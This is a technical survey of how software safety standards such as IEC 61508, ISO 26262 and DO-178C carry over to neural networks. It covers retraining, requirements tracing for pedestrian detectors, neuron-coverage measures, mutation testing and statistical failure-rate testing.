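Annex A of TR 5469 accepts every technique in IEC 61508's modification table for use with AI. It adds that developers should write a protocol in advance that defines which events lead to a new model and what must then happen. Configuration management, which records which version of everything went into a product, still works, even for a model's learned parameters. Dmitriev and colleagues found that DO-178C's objectives for configuration management do not depend on the technology, although the data sets are larger than usual.

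Impact analysis works for the inference code in the helicopter software. Valot and colleagues store the weights in a separate file and classify them as parameter data, the DO-178C category that Dmitriev's team had rejected as unverifiable for a large network. The code has to work for any weights whose combined size is smaller than it was before training began. After retraining the network, developers check the new file against that limit and repeat the accuracy tests, but the reviews and analyses of the code remain valid. The team assumed level C, one step stricter than Dmitriev's level D, and relied on statistical tests of the network's behaviour. They describe the result as a starting point for certification, so it is still unclear whether an authority will accept statistics in place of full verification.

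Impact analysis does not work for the network's behaviour, because a single weight can affect the output for almost any image, so developers cannot identify a part of the behaviour that retraining will leave unchanged. A lower average error does not rule out new mistakes either. In an experiment that Cima and colleagues cite, researchers removed about 30% of the arithmetic from an image classifier and retrained it. Its error on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 10,000 test images, fell from 6.75% to 6.60%, or from 675 wrong answers to 660. Those totals would be the same whether the new network corrected 15 images and made no new mistakes, or corrected all 675 and misclassified 660 others that the old one had got right.

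For a safety function, developers should therefore count the cases that the old network handled correctly and the new one does not. The helicopter paper gives no such count, although its software is built for retraining. Developers can try to reduce the number by training the new network to agree with the old one wherever the old one was right. This discourages new failures on the training images but guarantees nothing about other images. Eide and Holt (2026) propose in *ARC-2* that every confirmed failure become a compulsory test for later versions, which is also how good regression test suites for ordinary code grow.

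Regression tests lose their value sooner for a network than for code. If developers add a failed case to the training data, a later pass may show only that the network has memorised it. Even if they don't, choosing among many retrained versions by their score on one test set favours versions that happen to suit that set. Cima and colleagues warn that reusing a test set in this way can invalidate the statistical guarantees. Each major retraining therefore needs some fresh test data as well as the old cases.

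## Requirements, tracing and division into modules

A regression test, like any other test, compares the output with a right answer. Under all three standards, that answer comes from the chain of requirements that runs down the V from hazard to code. For the emergency brake, one software requirement is to calculate time to collision by dividing distance by closing speed. A programmer writes a function that does this, and a tester checks that 40 metres at 10 metres per second gives 4 seconds.

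Engineers trace this chain in both directions. They follow it down from the hazard to check that every requirement has been implemented and tested, and up from the code to check that every line is there to meet a requirement, which exposes functions that nobody asked for. This works for the code that calculates the time to collision, but not for the pedestrian detector used to control the same brake.

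### The argument that the chain breaks

Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012), described the problem soon after the standard first appeared. Their examples were airbags and the recognition of vehicles, and Salay and colleagues later applied the argument to pedestrians. It has three premises:

- Assurance under ISO 26262 needs a complete specification, because engineers check each level of the design against the level above.
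- Nobody can write a complete specification of "pedestrian".
- A training set is not a specification, because it says nothing about images outside it.

If all three are true, engineers can show that the network's layers compute correctly and that the detector is right about the sample images, but checking one level after another cannot show that the detector meets the safety requirement.

The premise about training sets is the hardest to dispute. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate it with points from a sine wave that happen to lie close to a straight line. An algorithm can fit a line to these points with little error, but no straight line can follow the wave.

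Software with a complete specification can be checked, but it can still be unsafe. The best evidence is an airbag case described in the same paper. The designers had specified that the airbag should open when acceleration in a certain direction passed a threshold. A car hit a pothole, which produced the same acceleration, and the airbag opened and led to an accident. The specification was complete and no programming error was to blame. The case reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009. Hand-written software has always relied on simplified descriptions of the world, such as this threshold. Engineers can look for weaknesses in a threshold before they build anything, but they can't do this with a learned rule because it doesn't exist until training is over.

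Salay and colleagues cite evidence that rules can only partly define everyday human categories such as "pedestrian", and that people also need examples. The gap in the tracing chain is therefore just below the requirement to detect pedestrians.

### Learned functions that do have a specification

Some learned functions do not involve a human category. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a small network from Collins Aerospace that advises pilots on the best cruising altitude. It replaces an algorithm that needed too much computing power, but testers can still use that algorithm to get the right answer for any input. The FAA has agreed with Collins on how to show compliance at level D. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies EASA's guidance to a network that compresses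 the large tables of an aircraft collision avoidance system, and those tables also give the right answer for any input. In both cases, requirements can be traced as far as the network's outputs, although its parameters remain unreadable.

Engineers can fully specify how accurately a network must estimate the charge of an electric car's battery, but they need measured batteries to test that accuracy. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) defines the charge as a percentage of the battery's total capacity, so it is clear what the network should output. The estimator can also fail in some of the same ways as ordinary sensors, such as a constant offset or a stuck value. But the true charge depends on temperature, age and how fast the battery is discharging, and no formula gives it exactly from the measurements.

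### Specifying part of what a pedestrian is

For the pedestrian detector, Salay and colleagues suggest partial specifications, which are rules that every answer must obey even though they don't determine the answer. For example, a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. Developers can use this rule to filter out false detections, but it doesn't help them find pedestrians the detector has missed. A year later, Salay and Czarnecki used eight feet instead, so even this simple rule involves some judgement.

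Rules that identify pedestrians are harder to find. Salay and Czarnecki consider the rule "has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, and is standing". Anything that fits this rule is very probably a pedestrian, but a person in a wheelchair does not fit it. Checking the rule in an image also requires definitions of "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to write than one for "pedestrian".

Another kind of rule avoids definitions by comparing two images. If F is the detector and g is a change that should make no difference, then

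F(g(I)) = F(I)

for every image I. For example, g might move the picture one pixel to the right or add falling snow. A detector that breaks this rule is wrong about at least one of the two images. A detector that never finds anyone satisfies it perfectly, so the rule is useful only alongside requirements on how many pedestrians the detector must find.

### Requirements by distance and condition

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) sets such requirements for a pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a driving simulator. The requirements apply once the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds.

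| Requirement | Result on test images |
|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy | 95.9% |
| Miss no more than 7% within 50 m | 0.31% |
| No more than 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m | 0.012% |
| Locate pedestrians within 80 m to within 50 cm | largest error 12.7 cm |

The detector met the limit on false detections only after the team added a second network that rejects images unlike the training data. Without that network, the false detection figure was 0.42%. The 95.9% is a share of all images, including some with no pedestrian, and the detector found 99.8% of the pedestrians. The tests used simulated daylight with at most one person in view, so they provide little evidence about real streets. They do show that engineers can write testable requirements for a detector without defining a pedestrian.

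It is less clear that these are the right requirements. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method for building safety cases, and then checked by experiment that it suited their brake. They did not calculate it from an acceptable number of collisions. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) identify this as a general weakness: safety cases for driving set requirements for the whole vehicle, safety cases for perception set them for a component, and the argument connecting the two is missing.

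The connection matters because the same miss rate can have very different consequences. At ten images a second, the braking system gets 40 images in its four seconds. If each miss were independent, a detector with a 7% miss rate would miss all five images in a run only about twice in a million runs. But if the detector always misses people in a certain kind of coat, and they make up 7% of pedestrians, the miss rate is the same and the car never brakes for them. Borg and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring that, in 99% of runs of five images, the detector miss a pedestrian no more than once. Their results table uses a looser figure of 97%. The detector reached 99.76%, which passes either threshold, but tracing is meant to catch this kind of mistake.

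*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes deriving the requirements from the hazard analysis instead. For each driving situation, engineers would state how far away the car must detect a pedestrian and how uncertain the detection may be, based on the risk of a crash if it is wrong. This is closer to the original chain, but someone has to estimate that risk for every situation.

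### Requirements on the data

Training images largely determine what a detector does, so developers also write requirements for the images. Borg and colleagues sort theirs under four criteria:

| Criterion | Example from the simulated brake |
|---|---|
| Relevance | every image shows a road from a vehicle's point of view |
| Completeness | pedestrians appear at all distances from 10 to 100 m and at every angle |
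| Balance | both sexes and different ages are represented |
| Accuracy | the box marked around a person is at most 10% larger than necessary |

A matrix links these to the requirements on the detector, so an assessor can see which images are supposed to support which requirement.

Relevance and accuracy are fairly easy to check, but balance depends on what the developers compare the data with. In Sweden, people under 20 account for 27% of pedestrian accidents but 12% of fatal ones. The team roughly matched the share in fatal accidents by making one of its eight simulated figures, or 12.5%, a child. It then kept all the images of the child for the final independent test and trained the network only on three adults, so the training data did not meet the age requirement even though the full dataset did. The detector's overall accuracy in the final test was still similar to its earlier results,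 perhaps because simulated people look much alike.

Companies that build real systems describe the link between data and model behaviour as loose. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said that teams set requirements on sensors, data and label precision, and that these "somehow should influence the model accuracy".

### The operating domain and ISO 21448

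"All distances and angles" is a meaningful requirement only if developers have described the operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which the car will drive. For the simulated brake, this is a single-lane country road on a clear day, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. The domain partly replaces the missing specification. Developers can't list every image of a pedestrian, but they can list conditions and link data and tests to each of them.

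EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning applies this in two steps. Developers first describe the domain of the whole system, then that of the learned component, and trace the parameters of one to the other. The component's domain also includes properties of its sensors, such as image brightness or blur from vibration. To check that the data is complete, developers can divide each parameter into ranges and count the examples in every combination. Ten parameters with five ranges each give almost ten million combinations. This check can reveal missing data, but it can't prove that the list of conditions is complete. EASA accepts that nobody can list every possible background in an image, and that judging completeness usually takes extensive work by experts.

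ISO 21448 provides a way to search for what is missing. It covers performance limits, such as a camera that sees poorly against a low sun, and the triggering conditions that make them dangerous, such as a pedestrian crossing at sunset. According to Skoglund and colleagues, it treats gaps in the specification the same way. In the pre-publication version that Borg and colleagues followed, engineers analyse the known triggering conditions and change the function where the risk is too high. They test the remaining known scenarios, then look for dangerous ones that nobody had thought of. They add any they find to the known scenarios and repeat the process until the estimated chance of meeting an unknown dangerous scenario is small enough.

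This approach suits perception better than ISO 26262 alone because it doesn't need a complete specification. However, engineers have to estimate how much danger remains undiscovered instead of checking whether the software meets its specification, and that estimate is much harder to check.

### EASA's W-shaped process

In a March 2020 report, EASA and Daedalean fitted data and training into the V-model by adding a second V, which makes the process W-shaped. Developers write requirements for the component and its data, collect the data and train the network on the way down the first V, then test the trained network on the way up. On the way down the second V, they turn the network into a program for the aircraft's computer. On the way up, they test that program, partly with the same test data, and then check it against the original requirements.

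Some requirements arise only during development, for example when developers choose how to prepare the images. EASA recognises that these may not trace to any higher-level requirement, so developers must validate them and pass them to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system.

A draft aviation standard, ED-324, uses the same W-shaped process. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the standard's emphasis on development processes over evaluation of the finished product. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the trained network, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. That concern seems justified, because a good process is weaker evidence about software that nobody can read.

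### What tracing to a data set loses

Suppose the car fails to brake for a man carrying a ladder. In hand-written code, an engineer could trace the failed requirement to the responsible lines and to the other requirements those lines implement. With a network, the engineer can trace the requirement to a condition in the operating domain, and from there to the training images. If none of them show people carrying large objects, that is a likely cause. If hundreds do, the cause could be their labels, the network's design or the training, and the engineer can't tell which from the trace.

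More is lost when tracing in the other direction, from the software back to its requirements. A reviewer who finds a line of code with no requirement behind it can ask why it is there. A network may have learned to recognise pedestrians partly by the pavement beside them, and reviewing the training data will not reveal this, because every image has a legitimate reason to be included.

Tracing therefore carries over only in part. Tracing down from the requirements still shows that developers have considered each one and collected data and tests for it. Tracing up from the parameters doesn't work, so it can't provide assurance that the software does nothing unintended. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a useful substitute in which developers record how each version of a model was produced, from raw data to finished network. This record helps investigators reconstruct what happened, but it doesn't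 explain what the network learned.

### Modules and end-to-end learning

ISO 26262 recommends small components, each with a single clear purpose, so that assessors can understand a large system piece by piece. The simulated brake is divided this way. Radar detects an object, ordinary code calculates the time to collision, and a network classifies the object as a pedestrian or not. Before the brakes come on, other components check for unfamiliar images and physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. Developers can set requirements and run tests at each boundary between components.

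End-to-end learning removes these boundaries by training one network to turn sensor data directly into steering or braking. Salay and colleagues advise against it because any parts that form inside such a network can change when developers retrain it. They also cite research suggesting that in some cases an end-to-end network needs exponentially more training data than a system with programmed parts. A system with modules can have the same problem if one of its networks does nearly everything.

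An advantage of the end-to-end approach is that nobody has to define "pedestrian" or label one. Testers can record whether the car hit somebody, as Borg and colleagues did in their simulated drives. But tests of the whole vehicle are then the only evidence about its driving, and they must cover every situation that testers would otherwise have divided between separate tests of perception and braking.

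Dividing a system into modules is also less useful than it seems when some of the modules are learned. Spanfelner and colleagues warn that engineers must test each component on the real output of the one before it, because it will never receive ideal data in use. A braking function that works with perfect pedestrian positions may fail with positions that jump from one image to the next. Modularity still works for the system around a network, provided that developers test the parts together. It does not work inside the network, which in an end-to-end design covers the whole driving function.

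## Code coverage and its neural network substitutes

A passed test shows that a module gave one right answer, but not how much of the module's code the test ran, which engineers measure as structural coverage. Tests of a neural network reach 100% code coverage almost immediately, so since 2017 researchers have been looking for an equivalent measure for the network's parameters.

### Statements, decisions and conditions

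Suppose the emergency braking software contains the line "if (A or B) and C, apply the brakes". A is true when the camera detects a pedestrian, B when the radar detects an obstacle, and C when the driver is not already steering away. A, B and C are conditions, and "(A or B) and C" is a decision.

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Decision coverage, also called branch coverage, requires every decision to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires each condition to change the outcome on its own. Four tests achieve all three:

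| Test | A: camera | B: radar | C: driver not steering away | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | on |
| 2 | false | false | true | off |
| 3 | false | true | true | on |
| 4 | false | true | false | off |

Test 1 alone runs every statement. Tests 1 and 2 together achieve decision coverage, but they would also pass if the programmer had forgotten the radar and written "A and C". Test 3 exposes that mistake. For MC/DC, tests 1 and 2 isolate the camera's effect, tests 2 and 3 the radar's, and tests 3 and 4 the driver's.

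A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives figures for five avionics units from 1995. About 81% of the units' roughly 20,000 Boolean expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while testing all 69 billion combinations would take almost 22 years at 100 tests a second.

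The tutorial covers DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C. DO-178B required statement coverage at levels A, B and C, decision coverage at levels A and B, and MC/DC only at level A. DO-178C uses the same three measures.

### What a gap in coverage reveals

Engineers working to these standards first write tests from the requirements, then run them and look for code that has not run. Code may be missed because a test is missing, because the requirements omit something the code does, or because the code serves no purpose. Hayhurst and colleagues warn against writing tests from the code to fill such gaps, because those tests cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented, and testers tend to accept whatever the code outputs as correct.

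*An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) reports all three kinds of gap in about 6,000 lines of C that controlled the orientation of a scientific satellite. Nobody had tested what happened when the satellite entered one mode with its solar panels already open. The code checked for implausible voltages, which the specification did not mention. One function was unnecessary, so the team removed it.

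The extra tests also found faults. An older version of the program had recorded the state of the panels as 0 or 1, and a newer one used four bits, one for each panel. Some code still compared the value with 1, so it treated four open panels as folded and used the wrong figures for the satellite's resistance to turning. The effect was too small for the earlier tests to detect. Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the testing time. One program is too few to judge how often this effort is worthwhile, but this case shows that coverage can find faults that tests based on requirements miss.

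Full coverage still doesn't prove that a program is correct. The four tests for the brake would all pass even if the designers had left out a necessary fourth condition.

### Why one image is enough

Inference code applies the same few lines to thousands of neurons, which are the numbers that a layer outputs. ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, can be written as an "if" statement. A single image will normally make some neurons active (above zero) and others negative, so the first test takes both branches. The decision has only one condition, so taking both branches also achieves modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

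*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks for tasks such as recognising digits, steering a car and detecting malicious software. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of each network's Python code, and for most networks a single input was enough.

Structural coverage is still useful for the inference code. If a line has not run after a thousand images, it may handle a type of layer that this network doesn't contain, and developers should explain or remove it. But full coverage gives no information about the parameters.

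### A two-neuron network that passes its tests

Even a measure that checks each neuron separately can miss an obvious failure. Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, and two neurons:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Suppose that y must never exceed 5.

| Input (a, b) | First neuron | Second neuron | Output y | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
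| (9, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 | no |

The first two tests run all the code and switch each neuron both on and off. The third input fails, although it activates the same neuron as the first. As long as the same neurons are active, a ReLU network computes one linear formula, in this case y = a − b. Testing one input doesn't show how large y can get for other inputs that activate the same neurons.

Ordinary code has the same weakness. If a programmer wrote "if a > b, then y = a − b, otherwise y = b − a", the same two tests would achieve full MC/DC, and (9, 0) would still fail. In both cases, a tester who starts from the requirement and tries values near the limit will find the fault.

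Coverage is more informative for hand-written code because its branches usually mark places where someone intended the behaviour to change. A programmer who knows that y must not exceed 5 adds "if y > 5, set y to 5", and decision coverage then requires a test that triggers this line. In a network, training determines where the behaviour changes, and those places may not match any requirement.

There are also far too many patterns of active and inactive neurons to test. LeNet-5, a small network for reading digits, has 268 neurons by Pei's count, which allows up to 2²⁶⁸ patterns, or about 5 × 10⁸⁰. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes testing every pattern as computationally intractable. The two-neuron network has only three patterns, but adding the test (0, 0) to cover the last one still doesn't reveal the failure.

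### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. They reasoned that each neuron tends to detect its own feature, so one might detect noses and another the colour red. If no test activates both neurons, testing will not reveal that the network mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car. With a threshold of 0.75, ten test inputs ran all the code but activated between 0.3% and 33% of the neurons.

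Neuron coverage depends strongly on the threshold above which a neuron counts as active. At a threshold of 0.75, a complete set of 10,000 test digits covered only 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in three digit-recognition networks. Sun and colleagues used a threshold of zero and found that a few images can cover 100%.

It is also unclear what developers should do about a neuron that no test has activated. If a line of code has not run, they can read it and write a test, correct the requirements or delete the line. For a neuron, they can search for an image that activates it, but no requirement specifies what the network should do with that image.

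Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer measures based on the range of values that each neuron takes on the training data. Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Most of these measures would still miss the failure in the two-neuron network:

| Measure | What the tests must do | Result for the two-neuron network |
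|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | activate every neuron | (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | make every neuron the most active in its layer | (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough |
| k-multisection coverage | produce values in each of k equal parts of every neuron's training range | finds the failure if the training range goes well above 5 and k is large enough |
| Strong activation coverage | push every neuron above its training range | if the training values stop at 1, (2, 0) and (0, 2) are enough |
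| Sign-sign coverage, the closest to MC/DC | switch one neuron and thereby change the sign of a value in the next layer | impossible, because y is never negative |
| Value-value coverage | change a value in the next layer greatly without switching any neuron | for a fivefold change, (1, 0) and (5, 0) are enough, with outputs of 1 and 5 |

Ma and colleagues tested their measures by adding adversarial images, which are altered slightly by an algorithm so that a network misreads them. For ResNet-50, a large image classifier, a measure of values outside the training range rose from 4.1% to 11.5%. They concluded that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects. But this result shows only that adversarial images produce unusual values, not that searching for such values finds the faults that matter on the road.

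The rise in k-multisection coverage is harder to interpret because the enlarged test sets contained twice as many images. Each image gives a neuron one value, so it can cover only one of that neuron's sections. With 10,000 sections per neuron, 5,000 images can cover at most half of them. The comparison did not include a test set enlarged with the same number of ordinary images.

Sun and colleagues generated pairs of images for ten small digit networks and reached 87% to 100% sign-sign coverage. In 6% to 19% of the pairs, the network classified two nearly identical images differently. These are real errors, but the algorithm looked for the closest image that met each coverage condition, so it was searching where adversarial images are found anyway.

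Surprise adequacy compares test inputs with the training data. According to *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the idea is that a good test set should be surprising compared with the training set. One version estimates how likely an input is, given the training data, and treats less likely inputs as more surprising. This would help in the two-neuron example if the training data contained only small differences between a and b, because (9, 0) would then count as surprising. However, a surprising image, such as one of pure noise, may still be irrelevant.

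### Does higher neuron coverage find more faults?

The original DeepXplore experiments already gave a reason to doubt neuron coverage. Pei and colleagues ran several networks on the same image and altered it until the networks disagreed. In three trials, they also rewarded the search for activating more neurons. This raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point, while the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues argued that the remaining cases were more varied, and that many near-copies of one error are of little use. That is a fair point, but they measured variety by pixel differences, which don't show that the errors had different causes.

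*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that adversarial images exist in almost every part of the space these criteria divide up, while natural images are sparse in it. A search for adversarial images will therefore find them almost anywhere, so finding them is weak evidence that the coverage measure guided the search well.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, examined whether networks with higher coverage are better. They generated tests with DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool, and retrained networks on them. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), coverage increased without a matching improvement in quality. DeepHunter was also less effective than projected gradient descent, a standard attack that does not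 use coverage and changes the image in whichever direction most increases the network's error.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested neuron coverage more directly. They modified existing attack algorithms to reward activating more neurons, then compared the resulting test sets. Increasing neuron coverage produced test sets that detected fewer defects, contained less natural-looking images and were more biased towards particular answers.

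Supporters of coverage have mostly responded by refining or combining the measures. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, concentrate on the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) offers a partial defence, which is that neuron-based measures and those based on other properties of the test set complement each other. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, provide a tool that reports six neuron-based measures, including a version of MC/DC. They tried it on networks including TaxiNet, which was built for autonomy.

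A better defence of neuron coverage would be that its critics mainly tested it as a target for generating images. Avionics engineers use code coverage to find gaps in tests they have already written from requirements, and a measure could be poor at the first job but useful for the second. To support this defence, someone would have to show that inactive neurons point to missing requirements or missing tests, which the experiments with adversarial images don't address.

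*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still argues from the analogy with code, where running more statements gives a better chance of finding the faulty one. The analogy is weak because a network usually has no single faulty part that a test could run. A typical wrong answer comes from many weights that also contribute to right answers.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined Neural Coverage, a leading newer measure, in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. They found that it lacks two basic properties of a coverage measure, because adding a test can lower the score and running the same tests in a different order can change it. Developers could therefore raise their score by deleting tests. They also questioned how the experiments supporting the measure had ranked test sets from worse to better.

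Structural coverage therefore still works for the inference code but not for the learned parameters. None of the neuron-based measures has yet been shown to replace it.

### Covering scenes instead of neurons

Developers can also measure which kinds of input they have tested. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel did this for a network that finds airport signs in camera images. They put the test images in folders named after the requirements, and reviewers checked that every requirement had at least one image. The tests used images from a flight simulator and about 50 frames from real cockpit videos.

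At first, the network did worse on the test images than on those used to tune it. The researchers found that two common causes of failure were too few training images for a particular condition and inaccurate boxes around the signs. They corrected both, and average precision rose above 99%. Engineers know what to do about a gap in this kind of coverage, as they do with a gap in code coverage, because people chose the categories and know what they mean. However, one image per requirement is a very low standard.

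Dmitriev and colleagues consider conventional equivalence classes impractical for networks, since nobody can tell which inputs a network treats alike. Developers can still divide scenes by conditions such as light, weather, distance and clothing, as they do when checking that their data is complete, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The following table assumes five possible values for each condition:

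| Number of conditions | All complete combinations | Combinations of any two conditions | Combinations of any three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 250 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 1,125 | 15,000 |
| 20 | 95 trillion | 4,750 | 142,500 |

Ten conditions form 45 pairs. Each condition has five values, so each pair has 25 combinations, for a total of 1,125. One test scene sets a value for every condition, so it covers 45 of these combinations. Covering all pairs takes at least 25 scenes and covering all groups of three takes at least 125, far fewer than the 9.8 million needed to cover every combination of all ten conditions.

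Testing pairs of conditions works well if failures depend on only one or two conditions. Hand-written code gives some reason to expect this, since about 93% of the expressions in the five avionics units had at most two conditions, although nested decisions can combine more. Nothing similar limits how many conditions a network's failures can depend on. A detector might miss children only when they carry umbrellas on wet roads at dusk, and a test set that covers every pair of these four conditions could easily leave out the scene that combines them all.

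Each scene may also need many images, and how many depends on the failure rate that the developers have to demonstrate.

A practical advantage of scene coverage over neuron coverage is that the list of scenes stays the same when a network's weights change, so developers can use it to compare versions. They must measure neuron coverage again whenever they retrain the network. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out that measures based on a network's structure take a lot of resources when the network is trained repeatedly. They recommend combining these measures with ones that don't depend on the implementation.

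Still images also leave out the sequence of events. In a scenario test, the car or aircraft moves in response to the network's output, which changes the next image. Dmitriev and colleagues left such tests out of their study but were evaluating simulations that search for informative scenarios by random sampling. Input coverage, like the equivalence classes it builds on, carries over only partly to learned software.

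### Testing the tests with deliberate faults

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect mistakes. Engineers make many copies of a program, each with one small fault, and count how many copies fail at least one test. If they change "(A or B) and C" to "(A and B) and C", test 1 fails because the brakes stay off. If no test fails, either the tests are too weak or the change doesn't affect what the program does.

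This method reveals more than neuron coverage does for the two-neuron network. Suppose an engineer doubles one weight, so that the first neuron computes ReLU(2a − b). The tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) now give outputs of 2 and 1, and both still pass. To catch the change, the engineer needs a test such as (3, 0), where the original network outputs 3 and the altered one outputs 6. If the weight grows by only 10%, a test with b = 0 must use a value of a between about 4.55 and 5. Smaller faults require tests closer to the limit, where the engineer is likely to notice that nothing stops the output from exceeding it.

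Mutation testing results are harder to interpret for a pedestrian detector. Changing one weight out of millions may not alter any decision, or may correct as many errors as it causes, so an altered network that passes all the tests could be as good as the original. Small changes to weights also differ from the mistakes developers make, such as wrong labels or missing scenes.

Faults in the training data are more realistic. Pei and colleagues trained one digit network on correct data and another on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled as ones. They generated images that the first network read as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the most similar training images. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. The method relied on comparison with a network trained on correct labels, which developers searching for unknown labelling errors do not have.

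## Testing to a target failure rate

Engineers can estimate the failure rate of software by running it on inputs drawn at random from those it will receive in use and counting the failures. IEC 61508 calls this probabilistic testing. Coverage and mutation scores describe a set of tests, but they don't measure the software's failure rate.

IEC 61508-3 recommends testing to a target failure rate, most strongly for validating software at SIL 4, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). In practice, the technique has played a minor part. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015), Ladkin and Littlewood wrote that they knew of very few cases in which anyone had shown that software meets its share of a safety function's target failure rate. IEC 61508 does not require anyone to show this.

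Probabilistic testing matters more for a learned component because it does not depend on how the software was built, so it works even when nobody can interpret the parameters. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends testing networks that detect people on a large database, whose size is calculated from the target failure rate and the required confidence.

### The 3/p rule

A demand is an occasion on which a safety function has to act, such as a pedestrian stepping into the car's path. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian with probability p on each demand, and the demands are independent. The chance that it passes n tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers choose n so that a detector this bad would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

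(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The same formula applies to functions in continuous use if testers count hours instead of demands.

| Target failure rate | Testing without failure, 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
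| 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 46 million hours (5,200 years) |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (520,000 years) |

Ladkin and Littlewood use the same factors. The table in IEC 61508-7, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, generally requires ten times as much testing for the same integrity level because it uses the lowest failure rate in each level's range. SIL 4 covers failure rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 demands, so the table requires 300,000 demands.

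Developers of a network usually expect a few misses. A test that allows one miss needs about 4.7/p demands, and a test that allows ten needs about 17/p. The developers have to set the number of demands before testing, because stopping as soon as the miss count looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

### Why one in a billion is out of reach

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights before seeing a single failure. The average wait would be 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

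Fixing faults during the test does not shorten it enough. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

They also considered testing faster than real time. At a tenth of a second per test, 16 days would be enough for a system that receives one input a month, but flight controls receive ten or more a second, so testing them at that rate would be no faster than real time. Tests of a pedestrian detector are easier to speed up than tests of most real-time software, because a data centre can run the detector on stored images much faster than a camera delivers them. But testers must also know whether each answer is right, which usually means people have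 to label the images.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same limit with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If someone knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is 50%. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, that person must first observe a billion failure-free hours. A shorter test is enough only for someone who already had good reason to trust the program.

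A record of earlier successes provides only a little of that trust. If a development method has met its target n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

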